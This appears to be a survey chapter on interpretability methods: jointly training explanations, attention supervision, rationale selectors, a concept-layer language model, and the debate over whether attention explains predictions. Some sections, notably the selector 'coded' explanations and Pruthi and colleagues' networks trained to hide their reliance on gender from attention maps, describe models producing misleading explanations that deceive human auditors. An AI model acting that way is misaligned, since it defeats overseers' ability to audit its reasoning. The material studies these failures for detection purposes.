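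Leave-one-out would give the same explanation for both members of that pair if it compared final probabilities, because the two produce identical probabilities for every altered image. The comparison between losses is harder to dismiss because changing the loss also affected LIME, although the two layers in that comparison were different classifiers, so their explanations could reasonably differ. The effect also varied by method. Gradient × input and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, improved consistently only in networks designed to be interpretable. An analyst can still run methods like leave-one-out and LIME on any model without knowing how it was trained, but can't assume that the results will be equally informative.

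## The case for training the explanation together with the model

*How to Probe* found that changing the loss function of one layer can make explanations more informative. Developers can therefore try to improve on the explanations that ordinary training produces by adding an explanation objective and training the whole model on it.

Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so supporters of joint training regard any readable internal states it produces as a lucky by-product. An explanation objective lets developers specify readability in advance and measure it on new data.

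*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* partially addresses the concern that equally accurate models can have different explanations. If every training run uses the same fixed list of concepts, explanations of the resulting models at least draw on that list, though they could still attribute the same output to different concepts.

### Two terms in one loss

Joint training minimizes a sum:

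L = L_task + λ L_expl

The task loss L_task is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The explanation loss L_expl is small when the explanation has the properties the developers want. The weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts, and setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training.

The classifier gave "The film is a waste" a 0.95 probability of being negative, with an attention weight of 0.65 on "waste". The task loss is −log 0.95, or 0.05. If a person marked only "waste", a common explanation loss is −log 0.65, or 0.43. With the explanation loss weighted by λ = 0.3, the total loss is 0.18. Raising the attention weight to 0.90 lowers the total to 0.08, with no change in the prediction.

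The two terms can also conflict. If the higher attention weight came with a lower probability for the right answer, say 0.90, the total would be 0.14, which is still better than 0.18. Training would then make the prediction slightly worse to make the explanation look better.

Explanation losses differ in what they shape and in how much they require developers to add to the model.

| What training shapes | What the explanation loss rewards | What developers add to the architecture |
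|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | High weights on words that people marked | Nothing |
| Weight matrices | Few nonzero parameters | Nothing |
| A written explanation | Text that resembles a person's explanation | A text generator, unless the model already writes text |
| A selection of words | Few words, preferably in unbroken phrases | A selector network |
| Named concepts | Activations that match concept labels | A concept layer |

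### Supervising attention weights

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a recurrent network with one attention layer to judge how one party in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", the answer is positive and the marked word is "respect". Their target divides the attention equally among the marked words and gives every other word none. The explanation loss measures how far the model's attention is from this target, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When only one word is marked, as in this example, the loss is the −log of that word's attention weight.

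The experiments used two collections of annotated text. MPQA contains opinions, and GFBF contains statements that one person or event is good or bad for another. Supervising attention made the model more accurate on both. When the two parties were given as related and the model only had to classify how, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF. Training the model to predict the same marks as a side task, which is a more common way to use them, reached only 63.0% and 85.1%. Marks on 100 examples improved performance by about 2.5 points.

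To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues found the most influential word in each sentence by leave-one-out, masking words instead of deleting them. They then went through the words in order of attention weight, highest first, and counted how many they had to check before reaching the most influential one. They also added up the attention on the words ranked above it. If the most influential word in "The film is a waste" were "film", with the second-highest weight, they would reach it on the second try, and the word ranked above it would have 0.65 of the attention. With random attention, the words ranked above the most influential one would have about 0.5 of the attention in total.

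| Model | Words checked | Attention on words ranked above |
|---|---|---|
| GFBF, ordinary attention | 8.5 | 0.78 |
| GFBF, supervised attention | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| MPQA, supervised attention | 17.0 | 0.69 |

The GFBF figures are for correct predictions. Ordinary attention did worse than random on GFBF, and supervision largely fixed this. With only 100 marked examples, the influential word already ranked about second.

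On MPQA, supervised attention was more convincing than ordinary attention but still a poor guide to what the model used. In about 700 comparisons, crowd workers found the supervised attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the ordinary attention 87.9% of the time. They preferred the supervised attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied. However, a reader of the supervised weights would have to check 17 words to find the one that mattered most, and the figure of 0.69 is worse than random.

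Zhong and colleagues suspect that the marks on MPQA were too long, averaging more than four words compared with fewer than two on GFBF. When an annotator marks "dissatisfaction over", half of the target attention goes to "over", which the model may not need. This is a reasonable guess, but the two collections differ in other ways, and they didn't test shorter marks on MPQA.

A more basic problem is that the loss compares attention with what people marked and never with what influences the output. Developers can satisfy it while the model takes its evidence from elsewhere, for instance from information about other words that the hidden state at "dissatisfaction" has absorbed. On GFBF the model's evidence happened to move along with its attention. (A similar loss can also push attention away from the words a model relies on, and researchers have trained models to mislead in this way.)

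*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* confirms the easier part of this result, that supervision made attention more plausible without reducing accuracy. A penalty favoring concentrated attention could also make it more plausible, but it reduced performance. A semi-supervised method avoided that loss. Attention was less plausible when the hidden states beneath it were more deeply contextualized, which fits the idea that mixing information across tokens is part of the problem.

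### Training a model to write its reasons

Attention supervision can train a model to highlight the word "waste" in a review, but not to state why the word makes the review negative. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human-written explanations. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man plays guitar on stage", and a person might explain that nobody can play guitar while asleep.

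One model encodes both sentences, predicts the label and then generates an explanation, starting from that label. The explanation loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word of the human explanation. Developers have to add a text generator to a classifier to train it this way, but they can train an ordinary language model without changing its architecture.

This loss rewards text that resembles what a person would write, so it directly optimizes plausibility. The model produces the label and the explanation from the same encoded sentences, but it can use different information from them for each. The explanation may therefore not match how the model chose the label, as Anthropic found when Claude described carrying the 1.

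In another design by Camburu and colleagues, the model writes an explanation first, and a separate network then chooses the label from that explanation alone. The label therefore depends on the explanation, but the design does not show why the model wrote that explanation instead of one supporting another label.

Liu and colleagues tried in 2019 to tie written explanations more closely to predictions with an "explanation factor". They first train a classifier to predict labels from human explanations. They then compare three probabilities, each for the correct label:

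EF = |p_generated − p_human| + |p_generated − p_text|

Here p_generated is the classifier's probability given the model's explanation, p_human is its probability given the human explanation, and p_text is the main model's probability given the original text. Suppose p_human is 0.90 and p_text is 0.85 for a favorable laptop review. If the model generates "It has a keyboard", p_generated might be 0.50, and the factor is 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75. If it generates "The screen is superb", p_generated might be 0.88, and the factor falls to 0.05. Training lowers the factor along with the other losses.

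The factor measures whether someone could recover the label from the explanation, so it rules out explanations unrelated to the label. But a model can learn to make its label recoverable without revealing how it chose that label. For example, "The screen is superb" would score just as well if the model had based its prediction on the price.

### Selecting words and predicting from them alone

In 2016, Lei and colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement with two networks. A selector reads the whole text and chooses some of the words. A predictor sees only those words and gives the answer. The two networks train together on a loss of the form

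L = L_task + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it doesn't. The middle term counts the selected words, so it favors short explanations. The last one counts the places where the selection starts or stops, so it favors phrases over scattered words. Nobody has to mark any words for this training.

This is the biggest departure so far from an ordinary classifier, because developers add a network between the text and the predictor. Unlike with attention, they can then be certain that the words "The film is" did not directly influence the predictor if it received only "a waste".

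The guarantee covers only the predictor, though. The selector has read everything, and it can influence the answer through its choice of words.

### How a selector can give away the answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training can favor selections that work as a code. A simple example is a data set with only two reviews, each with one label.

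| Review | Label | Informative selection | Coded selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is a waste | Negative | waste | The |
| The film is a joy | Positive | joy | nothing |

Under the coded scheme, the selector uses the whole review to determine the label, then passes on "The" if the review is negative and nothing if it is positive. The predictor learns to output "negative" when it receives a word and "positive" when it receives none. Both schemes give perfect predictions, but the informative one always passes on one word, while the coded one passes on half a word on average, so a penalty on the number of words favors the coded one. The penalty on broken phrases doesn't help, because "The" and "waste" are both single words.

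Jethani and colleagues prove a general version. The best solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features. When labels are uncertain, different combinations of features can encode different probabilities, and five words allow 32 combinations.

A user would notice that "The" is a strange reason to call a review negative. Other codes are harder to spot.

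Given a mixed review such as "The acting is superb but the plot is a waste", the selector could weigh the two halves, classify the review as negative overall and pass on only "a waste". This explanation would look sensible, but it would leave out the praise and the weighing that determined the answer.

A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes cardiac imaging the relevant evidence, while a normal level might make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which scan to pass to the predictor, without ever listing troponin as a reason. The predictor doesn't need the troponin level because the type of scan already reveals whether that level was abnormal.

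Their test for such codes, EVAL-X, is a separate predictor trained on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether each feature is kept or hidden. These random selections can't encode the label, so EVAL-X never learns a code. If a selection contains the evidence, EVAL-X should be able to use it. The table shows results for images of handwritten digits. L2X and INVASE train the selector and predictor together, while REAL-X is the researchers' alternative.

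| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. When its choice of pixel could not encode the answer, accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, also close to guessing, since about half of the images showed an enlarged heart.

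REAL-X prevents the code by training its predictor on random selections too, and training the selector to choose features that let this predictor make accurate predictions. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best. The next best method averaged 2.29. The drawback is that the predictor has to work with every possible selection, and the number of these doubles with each added feature.

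### Replacing hidden features with random values

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) presents a way to keep training the selector and the predictor together. Its simplest example is a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. Older methods usually replace a hidden feature with a fixed value such as 0, so the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day and the predictor can learn that 0 means "sales". Temperature then never appears among the reasons given for a warm day's sales, although it is the only reason.

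Hide&Seek replaces hidden features with values drawn at random from the data. A hidden temperature might become 18°C or 31°C, and the predictor can't tell whether that is the real one. To predict sales reliably, it needs the selector to pass on the true temperature. The selector sets a share m between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the predictor receives

z = m x + (1 − m) x̂

where x is the real value and x̂ the random one. Because m can vary smoothly, ordinary gradient training works on both networks at once. The explanation loss penalizes the total of the shares, with a weight that starts near zero and grows, so that the model learns to predict before it learns to be brief.

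Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which one feature determines which of the others matter. Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified that feature in a median of 100% of cases, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. The theory predicts that a code can hide the feature half the time, which matches INVASE's result almost exactly. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and run, REAL-X 76 seconds, and INVASE well over an hour.

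The proof that no code is possible applies to a slightly different method, which either keeps a feature or replaces it completely, and draws replacements that fit the features it keeps. Hide&Seek mixes values and draws each replacement independently, so a predictor could in principle learn to spot unlikely combinations. The researchers found no sign of this, even when features were strongly correlated. But on real credit-card records with artificial labels, in the three settings where one feature determined which others mattered, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant. It still did better overall than INVASE and REAL-X there.

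None of these experiments used text. Replacing most of a review with random words would usually produce nonsense, and a predictor might identify the real words by how well they fit together.

### Language models trained to be explained

Gao and colleagues survey how developers have tried to build explanation into language models. Some restrict the model to functions that people can plot, or tie its internal variables to named concepts. Others split the hidden state into separate parts or divide the work among specialized modules. These methods usually change the architecture.

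Training for sparsity is the main exception. A 2025 study led by Leo Gao (a different Gao) trained otherwise standard transformers while forcing most of their parameters to be zero. With so few connections, a model tends to do each task with a small group of parts that researchers can trace. These models are less capable than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of compute, run inefficiently on current hardware and are hard to scale up. According to the survey, a sparse model also isn't necessarily readable, since a part with few connections can still have several unrelated functions.

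According to the survey, researchers have tried most designs only at small or moderate scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses the problem of scale with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Steerling definitely modifies the architecture. It inserts a concept layer between the transformer and the output matrix, which splits the last hidden state into three parts:

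h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each concept has a learned vector and an activation between 0 and 1. The known part multiplies the vector of each concept that has a human-readable name by its activation and adds up the results. The unknown part does the same for concepts the model develops without labels. Because the output matrix scores each token with a dot product, the score splits into the same parts. Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 3.0, with 1.8 from the known concept "football", 0.7 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "football" and leaving the rest unchanged would lower the score to exactly 1.2.

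The training loss has four terms:

L = L_LM + λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_rec + λ₃ L_indep

L_LM trains the model on the ordinary task of predicting text. L_concept rewards it for activating a concept somewhere in a passage labeled with that concept. L_rec trains the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss, and L_indep discourages the two groups from duplicating each other. An automatic system produced the labels by tagging about 11 billion passages with more than 33,000 concepts.

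Steerling is also a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Masked words are normal inputs for it, so the objection that removing words produces inputs unlike the training data largely doesn't apply. Guide Labs scores input words with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. This method also uses blends of the mask and the real word, which the model didn't see in training, so the advantage is clearer for methods that only mask words.

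### What Steerling costs

Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of training compute. Adding the layer slightly changed how quickly the loss fell as compute increased, and the team found no sign of a penalty that grows with scale. The layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five such models. These comparisons don't show how much the concept layer itself lowers scores, because the models also differ in their data and training methods, so the small matched models are better evidence of its effect.

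Guide Labs considered dropping the remainder, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

### How Guide Labs tested faithfulness

The paper calls an attribution faithful if it correctly predicts what will happen when someone changes the model. For a change made directly at the concept layer, as with "football", this follows from arithmetic. But the arithmetic would work even if the concept vectors were random, because the remainder is whatever is left of the hidden state after subtracting the concepts. The fact that the three parts add up exactly to the hidden state is therefore no evidence that the concepts matter or that their names are right.

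The team recognized that the model could end up relying mostly on the remainder, so during training they randomly dropped parts of it to push the model toward using concepts. In the final model, concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score, but that share includes the unknown concepts, which had no human labels in training.

To check the names, the team listed the tokens that each known concept promotes most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.8 out of 5. The team had less success separating known from unknown concepts. The measure of overlap between them, for which lower is better, rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when the team trained the model to follow instructions.

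In the most direct test, called steering, the team added a concept's vector to the hidden states in earlier layers and checked whether the text changed accordingly. A language model rated the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2.

| Condition | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
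| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering clearly works, and it brought out concepts more strongly than describing them in the prompt, though the text was worse. After the main training run, however, roughly a third of concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the team added them. Further training, which included phases that trained the model to respond to added concepts, improved this. The improvement helps control the model, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts explain the model's ordinary predictions, because a model can learn to respond to an added concept without having relied on it to make those predictions.

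Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the last step, from concepts to output. It could show that the concept "football" raised the score of the word "goal", but the transformer below, which has ordinary attention and feed-forward blocks, computes how active "football" is. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable. To find out which words activated "football", an auditor would still need to use input attribution or interpret the layers below.

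## Whether attention explains if other weights give the same answer

An attention heat map explains an output only if the output depended on the weights it displays. Jain and Wallace describe a movie review for which the output barely depended on them. The heat map highlighted "waste", and the classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. When they moved the attention to "was" and changed nothing else, the probability was still 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

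That review comes from a large set of experiments on recurrent networks with one attention layer. Seven of the tasks were two-way text classification: judging sentiment in movie sentences and in full reviews, detecting drug side effects in tweets, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, telling world news from business news, and identifying each of two diagnoses from hospital discharge notes. Four tasks were question answering, and one was deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

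### Agreement with other scores

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores for the same words. They used Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of words in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half, so a τ of 0.40 means they agree on about 70% of pairs. The table gives averages, with a range where the two predicted classes differed. In the "one-word" network, each hidden state depends on a single word.

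| Task | Recurrent network, gradient | Recurrent network, leave-one-out | One-word network, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Movie reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In the recurrent network, attention agrees only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores. Those two scores agree considerably better with each other on every task except the one with sentence pairs. Long texts contain many irrelevant words that are ranked more or less arbitrarily, which could lower τ, but this noise should affect every comparison. Agreement with attention is much higher in the one-word network, which suggests that it is weak in the recurrent network because words are mixed before attention.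 Jain and Wallace admit that attention might still agree with the other scores on the few most important words, and that neither of those scores is the ground truth about the model.

### Different weights, same prediction

They then shuffled the attention weights of trained networks 100 times for each text, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the median change was small, even when one word had started with a large weight. For the review with "waste", it was 0.006.

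Shuffling is random, so they also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and 0.69 when no word has weight in both. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69.

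Diabetes notes were an exception. When the network detected diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think a few words in these notes are almost conclusive, so the prediction changes sharply without them.

The effect of shuffling on overall performance also varies more than the "waste" example suggests. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the shuffling on networks of the same design and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The score fell by 5.0 points on movie sentences, 13.4 on full reviews and 22.4 on anemia notes. So the weights matter for a fair number of long documents, though they don't matter for many others.

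### Why other weights work

One reason different attention weights can give the same answer is that hidden states can be nearly equal. Suppose the hidden state is (1.00, 0.50) at "waste" and (0.98, 0.52) at "was", with weights of 0.65 and 0.05. Swapping the two weights changes each number in the weighted average by only 0.012.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the hidden states within a text are. They took the cosine between each hidden state and the text's average hidden state, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a recurrent network on movie reviews, the mean cosine was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for random vectors. They then added a penalty on this similarity to the training loss. The mean cosine fell to 0.08, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%, and predictions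 became sensitive to shuffling the attention weights.

Tutek and Šnajder show the same problem from the side of the prediction. Because the weights sum to 1, the classifier's raw score is a weighted average of the scores it would give each hidden state alone:

score = Σ αₜ (θ · hₜ + b)

Attention weights can't matter much if each hidden state alone would produce nearly the same score. On news articles that the network classified correctly, an average hidden state alone gave a probability of 0.89. A penalty that kept each hidden state close to its own word's input vector lowered this to 0.62. With the penalty, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, while performance without shuffling fell by less than a point.

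Different attention weights can give the same output even when no two hidden states are alike. For example, if the value vectors at three positions are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, then weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted average of 1, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The middle word has the largest weight in the first set and zero in the second.

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same output in a transformer whenever the input is long enough. Suppose a head attends to 100 positions and its value vectors have 64 entries. A change to the 100 weights preserves the head's output if it satisfies 64 equations, one for each entry of the output. One more equation keeps the sum of the weights at 1. With 65 equations for 100 unknowns, the weights can move in at least 35 independent directions. None of the weights may become negative, but softmax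 makes them all positive, so some movement is always possible in principle, though there may be very little room if one weight is close to 1. With 512 positions, there are at least 447 independent directions.

A two-way classifier leaves even more freedom to change the weights, because only its final score has to stay the same. The average movie review in these experiments had 179 words. Keeping the score and the sum of the weights fixed puts two equations on the 179 weights, which leaves 177 free directions. "Attention is not not Explanation", the 2019 reply to Jain and Wallace, describes the success of their search as unsurprising.

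Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output, and call the rest "effective attention". In the three-position example it is 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for both sets of weights, which gives the same average of 1. But these numbers sum to 0.6, and in other cases some are negative, so they can't be read as proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, "efficient" attention, which is also unique but is still a probability distribution.

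A transformer may not be able to produce all these alternatives, because it computes its weights from queries and keys, and short query and key vectors limit which tables of weights are possible. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, generated 1,000 alternative tables for each of a set of movie reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. All of them met Brunner and colleagues' conditions, but the head's 64-entry queries and keys could not have produced any of them. A random sample can't rule out that the head could produce other alternatives, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights prone to being non-unique. Their more reliable remedy is to make the value vectors at least as long as the longest input. This change did not reduce accuracy on ten classification datasets.

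### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter make a related objection to the search for alternative weights. A network learns its attention layer along with its other layers, and the layers depend on each other. Jain and Wallace broke that dependence and chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that a single trained network could produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the evidence on correlations. They ran four tests on six of the two-way tasks.

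"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether each task needed attention by training networks that gave every word the same weight. On the two news-style tasks, F1 fell by less than a point (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). The paper dropped these tasks because showing that the weights can change without changing the answer proves little if the network never needed them.

Next they trained the network eight more times from different random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights stayed surprisingly similar on movie sentences. They varied a lot on notes from patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less impressive.

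For the third test, they gave the attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word separately and has to combine the words using those weights. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help this network. The table gives F1 scores for this test and the uniform-weights test. Its last column uses weights from the fourth test.

| Task | Recurrent, learned weights | Recurrent, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, recurrent network's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
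|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Movie sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The recurrent network's attention weights helped on every task, and they helped more than weights the simple network learned itself, so they contain information about which words indicate the label.

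The adversary in the last column is a complete network, trained to match the original's predictions while attending differently. Its loss is

L = TVD − λ KL

where TVD is the difference between the two networks' predictions and KL, weighted by λ, is the difference between their attention weights. This meets the objection to Jain and Wallace's search, since one set of parameters has to work for every text.

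Wiegreffe and Pinter found networks that make similar predictions with different attention weights, but they argue that attention is much harder to change than the original search suggested. Yet on movie reviews, the weights of one such network, trained as an adversary, differed from the original model's by 0.615 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69, while its predictions differed by only 0.022 and its F1 was 0.905. On the diabetes task, attention was harder to change without hurting performance, and a difference of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690. Tutek and Šnajder add that this adversary has to copy even the original model's mistakes, which probably pushes it toward similar attention, so the test may understate how much attention can vary.

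The adversary's weights usually guided the simple network poorly, which is good evidence that ordinary training finds weights with some meaning. But this evidence is about the simple network, not the recurrent one. The weight on "waste" may help the simple network because "waste" is a negative word, even if the recurrent network would have reached the same answer without attending to it.

### Removing the largest weights

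Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked whether attention at least ranks the hidden states beneath it correctly. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the others so that all the weights again summed to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

Some of these classifiers attend to words within each sentence and then to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. In only 8% to 12%, the class changed when the top sentence was removed but not when the random one was. This is partly because documents are redundant. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which is enough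 to classify it.

To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed weights in ranked order, highest first, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision was to each weight. In every classifier whose hidden states mixed information from several words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The attention ranking usually beat a random order, but they often had to remove a large share of the weights before the class changed.

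In the classifiers that didn't mix words at all, it took far fewer removals to change the class, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the results for Jain and Wallace's one-word network. Attention weights rank hidden states reasonably well when each state belongs to one word. Once a recurrent network has spread the evidence over many positions, removing a few of them has little effect.

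### Networks that hide what they use

All these removals and shuffles impose weights that the network would not have produced. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, point out that nobody would have relied on such weights as an explanation in the first place. They instead trained networks whose real weights are misleading, by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

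R = −λ log(1 − attention on forbidden words)

If half the attention is on forbidden words, the penalty is 0.69λ. If 1% is, it is only 0.01λ.

In one task, the network decided from a short biography whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make gender a useful clue, then forbade attention to words such as "she" and "Mr." Another task was to identify gender from pronouns. In a third, they attached an irrelevant sentence to each movie review and forbade attention to the review itself. The BERT figures are for the head with the most attention on forbidden words.

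| Network and task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention on them | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: attention on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, occupation | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Recurrent, gender | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| Recurrent, sentiment | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
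| BERT, sentiment | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% | under 0.01% |

The most striking result is from the sentiment task, where BERT put almost no attention weight on the review but still classified its sentiment correctly 90.7% of the time, which would be impossible without using the review. The recurrent network lost accuracy on this task, so hiding a model's use of the text from its attention weights sometimes lowers accuracy.

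The recurrent network fairly clearly got gender information from the hidden states next to the pronouns. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention weights on pronouns to zero, the network still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time. A simpler network, which doesn't mix information between neighboring words, fell to about 50%. In that network, longer pronoun vectors had compensated for the low weights.

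The penalty also worked on translation. It cut attention on the matching English words from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score of the German translations fell only from 24.4 to 23.7.

Three graduate students then looked at attention heat maps for the occupation task, 50 for each kind of network. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the penalized network's, although both networks relied on gender. They rated the penalized network's misleading maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary network's maps.

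Networks don't normally train under such a penalty, so this isn't evidence that ordinary attention weights hide which words a network uses. It does mean that a low weight on a word is poor evidence that the network didn't use it, which is probably the more important inference for an auditor checking for gender bias.

### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Jain and Wallace argue that if two very different sets of attention weights give the same prediction, neither can be called the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention gives "an explanation, not the explanation", and that a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

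A grocery receipt illustrates two separate issues with alternative attention weights. The receipt isn't a bad explanation of a $50 total just because many other baskets would have cost the same. But if everything in the shop costs $5, which ten items someone bought makes no difference to the total.

Requiring an explanation to be the only possible one seems too strict. Attention would almost always fail this test. For long inputs, algebra guarantees that other weights give the same output, and adversarially trained models show that a real network can produce at least some of those weights. But any calculation that adds up many inputs to get one number, such as the total on a receipt, would fail too, because other inputs could have given the same result. Jain and Wallace accept that some people may be satisfied with an explanation that is sufficient but not exhaustive, though they would prefer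 a model to highlight every plausible explanation.

Even if one explanation among several is enough, attention explains an output only if the weights made a difference to it. Free directions, along which the weights can change without affecting the output, are no objection by themselves, because the weights may still matter in other directions. Nearly equal hidden states are a serious objection, because almost any weights would then give the same output. Shuffling or removing weights tests for this fairly directly, and recurrent classifiers often fail. They do better on diabetes notes with a few conclusive words, and after training that keeps hidden states distinct. Tutek and Šnajder therefore count it in a network's favor if changing its attention weights ruins its predictions.

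So the weaker standard is better, but it doesn't justify using the usual heat map to explain a recurrent classifier, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't claim that it does. They say their own adversarial models should concern anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention weights, and they defend attention mainly as a possible source of plausible explanations.

### From recurrent classifiers to current language models

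Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks with one attention layer. Current language models differ from these networks in ways that could make the results either more or less applicable. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found in 2019 that attention over a single text in a recurrent classifier acts much like a gate that scales each hidden state. This doesn't hold for self-attention, the kind used in transformers, so results from shuffling attention weights may not carry over to them.

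The algebra does carry over, because it was already about transformers, and long prompts leave each head many directions in which its weights can change without changing its output. Depth may also make the problem worse. Tutek and Šnajder stacked recurrent layers under the attention layer and found that shuffling the attention weights lowered the score on movie reviews by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. They call these results preliminary.

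Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly changed the attention in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. Average attention in these models falls steeply with distance. In GPT-2, a token 50 positions back gets about 90% less than one 5 positions back. They wanted to know whether this decline limits what the models can use, and whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help carry information over long distances.

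They added a constant δ to the raw attention score of every such token, in every head and layer, before softmax. At the highest setting, δ = 2, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller Llama. If attention to these tokens were what mattered, the models should have handled distance better.

| Model | Effect of the extra attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
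| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Worse by up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones, about zero overall |

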